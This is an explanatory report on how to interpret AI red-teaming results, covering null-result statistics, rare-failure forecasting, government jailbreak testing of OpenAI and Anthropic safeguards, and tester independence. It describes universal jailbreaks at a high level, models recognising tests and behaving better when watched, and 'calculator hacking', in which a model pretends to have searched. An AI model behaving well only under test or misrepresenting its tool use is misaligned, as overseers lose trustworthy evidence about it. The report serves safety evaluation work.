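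Attack prompts are rarely independent, because developers often write many of them from one template. Kaur suggests a rough correction, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 to about 1.1 per cent.

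The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two public attack benchmarks with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. By a standard measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the users' messages. The benchmark prompts may still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

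### How much a null result should change someone's mind

An upper limit doesn't tell an executive how much more confident to be that a model is safe. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that its risk is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. After n independent runs that all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

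[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

The executive multiplies her earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this number.

Suppose a team of experts would find harm in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing is then one ninth as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). An executive who started at even odds should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10 per cent. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds, and this campaign provides 3.17 bits.

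A fixed set of prompts usually provides far less evidence per prompt. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 per cent, a developer needs a null result on about 4,400 prompts to match that one campaign. A null result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by only 23 per cent. The same 520 prompts are much more useful for common failures. If the two rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, a null result cuts the odds by a factor of nearly 14. Even one failure in 520 would be evidence for the lower rate, since a model with the higher rate would fail about five times.

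The gap between q₁ and q₀ matters more than the size of q₁. If the experts find harm in 90 per cent of unsafe models but also in 85 per cent of acceptable ones, a campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds by only a third. An attack success rate measured on unsafe models would be the same in both cases. (These values of q₁ and q₀ are Kaur's illustrations and don't come from real red teams.)

The formula also shows why attacks lose their value for assessment once a model has trained on them. Suppose a stored collection of attacks would originally have succeeded against 90 per cent of unsafe models (q₁) and 10 per cent of acceptable ones (q₀). Developers then train every model on the collection. Some models learn to handle harmful requests in general, while others learn little more than to refuse these prompts and remain unsafe. Both now resist the stored attacks, so q₁ might fall to 2 per cent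 and q₀ to 1 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a null result is then 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. An executive who thought the model was 50 per cent likely to be unsafe should lower that estimate only to 49.7 per cent after a null result.

Running the same attacks again adds little evidence about the remaining risk, because the runs aren't independent. But if a rerun found a failure, the odds that the model is unsafe would double.

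To estimate q₁, the developer needs what Kaur calls a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. The testers attack it in the usual way, and the developer counts how often they succeed. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model the developer already knows is acceptable.

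The positive control can also overstate the testers' chance of catching the new model. This happens if the new model behaves well because it recognises a test and the control model doesn't recognise it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The odds that the model is unsafe then have to fall by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 per cent, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097. Three of the expert campaigns described above would also be enough, if they were independent.

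### One campaign is one trial

Kaur counts a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts to a chatbot, because the prompts are not independent. The expert chooses each one after reading the previous reply, and if the expert has misunderstood how the model works, all 100 may fail for the same reason. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different tester or random seed and no shared information.

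If the 100 prompts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the chance of success at about 3 per cent per prompt. If the whole campaign counts as one trial, the exact formula puts the upper limit on the chance that another such campaign would succeed at 95 per cent. After five independent campaigns with no success, the limit is still 45 per cent. A developer can draw a stronger conclusion from so few campaigns only by using evidence about the testers' skill, such as their results on a positive control.

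Few developers have published enough information for outsiders to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, dated from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. None gave the information needed to correct for related prompts. More recent documents may be better.

That one harm rate apparently comes from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. By Kaur's account, Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts, and four of its responses were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The result is useful because the prompts were held out and the counts are exact. The failure rate is 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent.

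Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had failed. Users receive individual responses, and the failure rate per response is unknown. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the four prompts that failed produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2 to 1.2 per cent of the total. Anthropic noted that about half the responses to one of these prompts showed the problem, so the five responses to a prompt weren't independent trials.

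### Counting the failures seen once

A developer whose testers found failures can use those failures to estimate how much the testers missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they sample butterflies. They have probably found most of the common species if they have seen nearly every one many times, but if they have seen many species only once, there are probably many more they haven't seen.

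The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number:

chance that the next attempt reveals an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of attempts

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on German naval ciphers during the Second World War.

It works without any knowledge of how many types exist or how common each one is. If type i has probability pᵢ of appearing in an attempt, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n attempts is the sum, over all types, of

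n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). The second factor is the chance that type i has not appeared in n − 1 attempts. The sum is therefore the expected total probability of the types still unseen after n − 1 attempts, which is almost the same as after n.

For the chatbot with 100 equally common types of failure, testers who make 1,000 attempts should see about 30 types exactly once. The estimate is then 30/1,000, or 3 per cent, which is about the actual combined probability of the 61 types they haven't found. With random variation, the estimate would usually fall between 2 and 4 per cent. The developer can calculate it from the testers' records before repairing anything.

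However, the estimate can depend almost entirely on how types are defined. In the earlier example, the 40 failures in 1,000 attempts fell into three broad kinds of harm. If those are the types, the testers saw none of them exactly once, and the estimate is zero. If each failure is its own type, the estimate is 4 per cent, the same as the attack success rate. A sensible definition would group failures that the same repair is likely to fix, but developers often don't know which those are until they have tried.

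### Lessons from software fuzzing

Software testers have used Good-Turing estimates on a much larger scale. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs for another program to see whether any exposes a bug. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the chance that the next input triggers a bug when testers have found none so far.

When testers have found no bugs, a direct Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new one is zero, because it relies on the number of bugs seen exactly once. Testers avoid this by counting parts of the code, or paths through it, that have run only once. This count gives an estimate of the chance that the next input does anything new, and that chance can't be lower than the chance that it triggers a new bug. *STADS* (2018), which introduced this approach, gives an example in which the estimate fell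 from 7 in a million after twelve hours of fuzzing to 0.8 in a million after a day. A tester could stop once the estimate was low enough.

Language models have no obvious equivalent of a line of code that has never run. A red team could count the topics or attack methods it has tried, but a model may fail on a familiar topic for a new reason, so that count wouldn't set an upper limit on the remaining risk.

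Fuzzing researchers have also found that the estimate can be badly wrong in either direction. It can be too high when several new things appear together. Lee and Böhme describe a program whose hundredth run enters a rarely used branch and executes about a thousand new pieces of code. The standard estimate jumps to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. They suggest counting the runs that contain something seen only once, rather than counting every such thing. In their example, that gives an estimate of 3 per cent (3 runs out of 100). On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of the standard one's. A red team could likewise count a conversation once, however many new kinds of failure it contains.

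The estimate can be too low when testers use earlier results to choose later tests. Many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so their chance of finding a given bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random testing "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk in this case. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

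This is the more worrying error for AI developers, because human and automated red teams adapt, and so do real attackers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers with no more resources than the tester and no more efficient tools. A two-week test by eight people could support a claim about similar attackers with similar time, but not about a specialist who spends three months on the model.

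### When repairs are incomplete or cause new failures

Good-Turing estimates cover only the types of failure that testers haven't seen. After repairs, the full risk is

unseen types + what is left of the repaired types + new failures caused by the repairs

In the example with 100 types of failure, the unseen types cause failures in about 3 per cent of attempts. If each of the 39 repairs stops only half of its target failures, the total failure rate rises to about 4 per cent. If the training also creates a new failure that occurs once in 100 attempts, the total returns to its original 5 per cent.

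The estimate can also be too high after training, because fixing a language model's known failures often reduces undiscovered ones too. Earlier experiments suggest that one round of training roughly halves the success rate of new attacks. A developer can't calculate the net effect from records of the old model, and has to run a new red-teaming campaign on the retrained one.

Engineers who repeatedly test and repair a product often plot its failure rate over time and project the curve forward, which they call reliability-growth modelling. In the simplest version, a product starts with N faults that each add λ to the failure rate, and every repair removes one of them. After k repairs,

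failure rate = λ × (N − k)

This gives the right answer for the 100 types of failure (0.0005 × 61, or about 3 per cent) because in that example every type is equally common and every repair works perfectly and does no damage. Meta's falling count of failures per tester per hour was an informal curve of this sort. To project it forward, Meta would have had to assume that later testers and repairs would be like the earlier ones.

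Failure rates in actual use don't always fall from one release to the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often four of OpenAI's models gave replies with disallowed content in real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows five of the nine categories, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
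|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

Six of the nine rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5, and only two fell at every release. Each release changed much more than the known faults, and the users and the instructions given to the model changed too, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's repairs failed. Rates often varied more within the life of one model than between models. But a developer who had fitted a falling curve to the first two rates for sexual content would have mispredicted the next two.

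### Forecasting failures in real use

Williams and colleagues wanted to predict such rates before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they used the share of bad replies as the forecast.

They compared this simulation with a stored set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, similar to those in a replay test, for disallowed content across three releases. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while the stored prompts did so in 7, barely better than chance.

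Three of the six misses involved extremist content. The stored prompts for it produced no failures in any version of the model, so they gave no prediction. Meanwhile, the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6. Without those three cases, the stored prompts were right 7 times out of 10. They may therefore give some information about common failures, but they did not detect large changes in the rate of this rare one.

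The simulation predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, though it was usually closer when a rate changed a lot. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulated and real software, which they say they can fix.

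Another advantage of simulation is that models are less likely to recognise it as a test. When GPT-5.2 classified its own conversations, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

The researchers also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real replies by GPT-5.4 and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred at a rate of 0.00286 per cent or more (about 29 per million replies). The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower for one specific failure that auditors always recognise. The researchers more cautiously assumed only that their audit would catch any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is limited. The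 audit would have caught calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

A much rarer failure could still be serious. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Larger samples are expensive, so several groups have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur from small samples.

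Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rare replies to a single prompt. They put 313 plainly harmful requests to five fairly small models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but for 74 per cent it gave a harmful reply at least once in 10,000 tries. Some of that increase may come from the automated judge's occasional mistakes, which also add up over so many tries.

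To avoid taking 10,000 samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, then corrected for the change. Each harmful reply counts as

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

so a reply that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would probably find no failures at all. The method needs access to the model's internals, which developers have and most outsiders don't. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate on a repaired prompt is weak evidence about a paraphrase of it.

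Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed the variation between prompts. They estimated the probability p that each prompt in a small test would produce the harmful behaviour, even if it hadn't yet done so, and converted p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Among the most dangerous prompts, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, about a third of such forecasts were too low.

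After a fix, a developer could use this method to learn more from a test that finds no failures, because prompts that cause a failure 1 per cent of the time and prompts that almost never do look the same if the tester tries each one once. But Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in real use would come from the same source as those in the test, and they didn't study attackers who adapt. Most of their misuse forecasts also concerned one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to measure than harmful replies in general.

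Automated red teaming has the opposite weakness. It adapts its prompts to find severe failures, so it can't show how common those failures are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to estimate their probability while still searching for them. A program draws random prompts from a defined distribution, keeps the fraction with the most severe replies, explores similar prompts whose replies are at least as severe, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions gives the overall probability. If the program keeps 10 per cent in each of two rounds and 30 per cent of the final group reach the target severity, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent.

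Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of severe failures with as few as 200 evaluations, but those failures were extremely long or repetitive replies, not dangerous ones. The prompts were also artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially when the researchers used a different model to build them. Eshra and colleagues say their results don't estimate how often the failures happen in real use. To estimate how often deliberate attacks will cause failures, a developer would need to know which prompts attackers will send, and attackers can change their prompts as soon as the developer repairs the model.

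## Must a red team be independent of the developer?

When testers report no failures, the value of their report depends on whether they would have found and disclosed a serious one. A developer's own staff may be under pressure to finish before a release date, or reluctant to embarrass colleagues. Some writers therefore want red teams to be independent of the developer. Others regard red teaming as a method anyone can use, and still others think independent assessment is a separate activity that needs its own name.

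The wording matters because governments and companies have relied on it. Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red teaming in the 2023 US executive order on AI, but found that its definition did not specify who besides developers should take part or how to report the results. They accept red teaming as a useful umbrella term, but think that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI safety verges on "security theater". The organisers of only three of the six exercises they examined had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour found.

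### Independence as part of the meaning

Military practice gives this view some support. The Defense Science Board's 2003 task force counted groups that provide independent judgement as one kind of red team, and its Midway case shows why independence can matter. But the task force meant independence from the people who made the plan, not from the whole organisation. By that standard, a team employed by the developer could count as independent if it didn't answer to the people who build the model.

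In *Red Teaming AI*, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) argue that to be truly effective, red-teaming practices "must be concrete, transparent, and independent". Otherwise, they warn, red teaming could become a "mere rubber stamp for industry's products". This is more a condition for good red teaming than a definition of it, since a team that didn't meet it would still be red teaming, though badly.

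They also point out that different people find different faults. A competitor's engineers, an academic laboratory and advocates for neglected patients would each notice different problems in a healthcare chatbot. That is a good reason to recruit a varied team, but a developer could hire all of these people and still control what they test.

At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). The objection is strong, but it applies mainly to grading, because a company that attacks its own model to find things to fix isn't necessarily grading itself.

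Ordinary usage is also a reason not to define red teams as independent. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98 per cent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that AI laboratories "should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models". The word "external" would be redundant if every red team were external.

### A method that anyone can use

The 2023 executive order, since revoked, is a clear example of a government treating cooperation with the developer as normal. Its definition of red teaming included the phrase "in collaboration with developers of AI", and it instructed federal agencies to write guidelines to help developers run such tests themselves.

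AI companies mostly use "red team" to include teams that work for the developer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal red teams, which work for the company, from external ones, which work "sometimes in collaboration with a lab or company". Microsoft has an internal AI red team that consults outside experts on particular harms, and Meta organised its own red teaming of Llama 2. Anthropic's 2022 definition of red teaming included updating the model afterwards, which an outside team usually can't do.

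Testers who cooperate with the developer can learn how the safeguards work, test the likely weak points first, and report failures to the people who can fix them. The disadvantage is that a company can use the term "red teaming" both for a few afternoons of testing by its own staff and for months of work by outside specialists. Fazelpour and colleagues say such loose definitions give companies "a superficial way to self-certify their products".

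### Red teaming and assessment as separate activities

Wood and Duggan's warning that red teaming "is not an audit" reflects the view that the two activities need different names. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add to the evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, whereas red teaming is meant to "granularly stress test safeguards and provide data for evaluation development".

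Lama Ahmad, then OpenAI's red teaming lead, had made a similar distinction at the 2024 workshop. She separated external red teaming, which looks for new risks, from assessments by specialists such as government AI safety institutes, and she separated both from independent research.

In practice, red teaming and independent assessment have been hard to keep separate. Less than a month after the workshop, Ahmad and colleagues listed "independent assessment" as one of four goals of external red teaming. By the following summer, the UK government's institute, an assessor in their scheme, was attacking OpenAI's safeguards and reporting weaknesses for the company to fix.

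OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has more useful definitions. It defines an assessment as a broad judgement about whether evidence supports a claim, and an evaluation as a particular test within that assessment. Red teaming can then be one way of getting the evidence, and sometimes it is necessary. For example, the playbook recommends that anyone who claims a safeguard can withstand expert misuse should test it with the strongest credible attack. A weaker attack may support only a narrower claim, such as that the safeguard resists simple prompts.

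These definitions don't specify who carries out the assessment, so a developer's assessment of its own model can qualify, whether or not the result is credible.

### What an insider's result is worth

If a developer's employee finds a working attack, other people can check it by rerunning it. OpenAI's own automated red teaming of GPT-5.6, for example, looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the best jailbreak succeeded on 83.0 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks when the safeguards didn't block anything. The model scored 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak, so the attack hardly reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time.

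There is no reason to discount this discovery just because employees made it, since OpenAI would presumably have preferred not to find it. Outsiders' discoveries need checking too. OpenAI's safety bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, requires that the behaviour in reports of hijacked AI agents be reproducible at least half the time.

A failure to find anything is harder to check. Others can repeat the search, but they can't tell from a clean report how hard the first team looked or what it left out. Kaur's likelihood ratios show how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that a team finds harm in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, but now reports only a share r of what it finds. The odds that the model is unsafe should change by these factors:

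after a reported failure: (0.9 × r) / (0.1 × r) = 9

after a clean report: (1 − 0.9 × r) / (1 − 0.1 × r)

The share r cancels out of the first factor but not the second. An executive who starts at even odds should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 90 per cent after a reported failure, whether the team reports everything it finds or only half. After a clean report, the chance should be 10 per cent if the team reports everything, but 37 per cent if it reports half. The figures for half reporting also apply to a team that reports everything but, through lack of effort, is half as likely to find harm in either kind of model.

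The cancellation depends on r being the same for both kinds of model. If employees mainly hide the worst failures, a failure they do report is weaker evidence that the model is unsafe, but it is still a real failure that somebody else can reproduce.

A clean report's reassurance depends on more than the team's independence. Suppose an outside team reports everything it finds, but has so little time that it finds harm in only 30 per cent of unsafe models and 3 per cent of acceptable ones. If it reports no harm, the executive should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 42 per cent. She learns less from this than from a clean report by the insiders who hide half their findings.

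Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how little some clean test results can establish. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that internal and external red teams had found no universal jailbreaks. SC Media reported that 2,000 submissions to a private bug bounty produced no jailbreaks of any kind, but that a few other outside testers did find some.

Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* attributes the decision to reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. Their method may not have been universal, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement. But the bounty's clean result did not mean that outsiders couldn't get past the safeguards.

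These differences are a good reason to leave independence out of the definition. If the definition required independence, OpenAI's discovery of the GPT-5.6 jailbreak wouldn't count as red teaming, even though whether the attack works doesn't depend on who found it. However, a company that cites a clean report as evidence of safety should say who did the testing and what they stood to gain or lose. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for red-teaming exercises similarly covers how many testers came from inside and outside the organisation, what incentives they had, who will see the reports and who is responsible for the repairs.

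### Who attacks and what the findings are for

Both developers and outsiders can attack a model, either to repair it or to judge its risk. OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 jailbreak for repair. It added further safeguards, and the attack's success rate fell from 10 per cent to zero.

OpenAI assessed its gpt-oss models in-house. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Before release, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as a malicious user might, to estimate how dangerous somebody could make it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods instead. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

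The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has done both kinds of work from outside. In 2025 it helped OpenAI and Anthropic repair their safeguards. In September 2026 it published its red team's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

| | Findings used for repair | Findings used to judge risk |
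|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss |
| Outside team | UK AISI's 2025 attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards | UK AISI's 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra |

Some tests fall between the table's two rows, such as those Google assigns to employees who don't work on the model. The columns can also overlap, since OpenAI is free to use the evaluation of GPT-6 Astra to improve its next model.

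### The UK institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic

UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* states that this work is meant both to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. The developers take part voluntarily.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US counterpart of UK AISI. In May 2025, the UK team began looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and its internal policy guidance. It also let the team read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations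 for danger. During testing, OpenAI disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts and turned off some defences so that the team could attack the others separately.

In each round, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two sides met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to the results. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the vulnerabilities by changing its software and others by changing how it enforced its policies, and in some cases it trained its classifiers further. Some of the findings therefore became training data for the safeguards, even though a government team produced them.

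OpenAI also used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks both to improve and to measure its monitoring, so the measurement has the usual limits of a replay test.

The later rounds are better evidence, because the testers made new attacks on the strengthened system. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have led to a ban in ordinary use. Because the institute had privileged access, its successes may exaggerate what an ordinary attacker could do, but a failure would have been more reassuring than one by a team without that access.

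Anthropic had a similar collaboration with the UK and US teams. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the teams tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They also found vulnerabilities after release. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection from none to full, descriptions of how the safeguards worked and of their known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores during testing. At critical times, the teams and Anthropic were in contact every day.

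One of the universal jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. This kind of repair is the most likely to help against attacks that nobody has found yet. The government teams also commented on what evidence Anthropic needed to support its assumptions about threats, so their work wasn't only about repair.

UK AISI has continued this testing with newer models, and the results have been less reassuring. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

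UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but UK AISI expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks. OpenAI's own automated search had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 processor, and its best attack no longer worked after the fixes. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

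A reader who saw only the zero for OpenAI's own attack, or only the statement that every private finding had been dealt with, could easily have got too favourable a picture. Both were about known attacks, whereas UK AISI's forecast was about future ones. The institute's independence may not explain the difference, because the private testers were outsiders too and had unusual access to the safeguards. The UK team may have been better at finding this sort of jailbreak, or have used different methods.

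### External testers on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI (2025) describes the members of its Red Teaming Network as "trusted external experts", but OpenAI decides most of the conditions under which they work. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a campaign begins with decisions about what to test and whom to invite, and OpenAI's internal teams generally set the first priorities. OpenAI then chooses which version of the model the testers can use, writes their instructions and usually specifies how they record their findings. The testers can influence the plan and often have considerable freedom in exploratory work.

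Afterwards, OpenAI decides which of the recorded replies violate its policies and whether the policies need to change. It also uses the findings to improve its products. Red teamers testing the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate a larger set of prompts from some of theirs, then built automated tests from that set.

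Using outside testers is a sensible way to find problems that the company's own staff would miss. Testers of GPT-4o's voice mode, for instance, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI used the data to develop a safeguard against this and a test for it. Working with the same testers repeatedly also helps, since they already know the product and which attacks worked before.

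Ahmad and colleagues argue that inviting independent experts makes the results more trustworthy by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". It probably does, because experts employed elsewhere have less to lose from an unwelcome finding. But these experts provide "input into risk assessments", and OpenAI makes the assessment. The paper also acknowledges that testers may have a stake too, since early access to a model can give them an advantage in research or business. It recommends combining red teaming with risk thresholds set by people outside the company.

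Crowdworkers are a clearer case of testers who are external but not independent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that the company hires workers through outside platforms to help improve its models, including by adversarial testing. These workers aren't Anthropic employees, but they test the models on its behalf, so their work isn't an independent assessment of the company.

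Even OpenAI's third-party assessors, who use their own methods and reach their own conclusions, work under some restrictions. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and contract excerpts that OpenAI has published classify their work as the company's confidential information and require its written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check their accuracy. It offers to pay the assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

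It does make unwelcome findings public, as with the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. But when an assessor under such a contract publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the assessor found nothing, chose not to publish or didn't get permission.

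## What makes a tester independent, and does independence change the findings?

A tester from outside the company may still depend on the developer for income, access to the model or permission to publish. To judge how independent a test was, readers need to know who chose the tester, who paid, who decided what to test, how much access and time the tester had, who could publish the results, and whether the tester also sells repairs.

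Standards on these points are recent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, requires signatories to arrange independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded by eight evaluation and research organisations in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

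*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, in which outside auditors would use confidential information to check what developers say about safety and security. The lead author works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes the auditing of AI developers, and several of the authors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from such audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has the opposite interest, since its members would have to open their systems to the auditors. It has published its own account of how its members use third-party assessments.

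### Choosing and paying the tester

A developer that picks its own tester can pick one that rarely finds much. This could happen unintentionally if the developer prefers testers who are quick and easy to work with. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, which would make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor.

AEF-1 requires that payment not depend on the results, and that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues support both rules but don't think they are enough, since a tester may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report. A compulsory annual audit, like the one in Illinois, stops developers from avoiding audits, but if developers choose their auditors, the auditors will still want to be rehired the next year.

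Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. This limit would be hard to apply to AI because there are so few leading developers. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could earn more of their income elsewhere. They also say that lead auditors should hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and that people who leave a developer to join an auditor should wait before auditing their former employer. If the wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

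Someone other than the developer could also pay. Insurers are promising candidates because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Regulators could run a fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would weaken the financial link between a developer and its assessor, but the Forum's members are the companies that need assessing, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on who ran it. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence about how well any of them works.

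### Scope and publication

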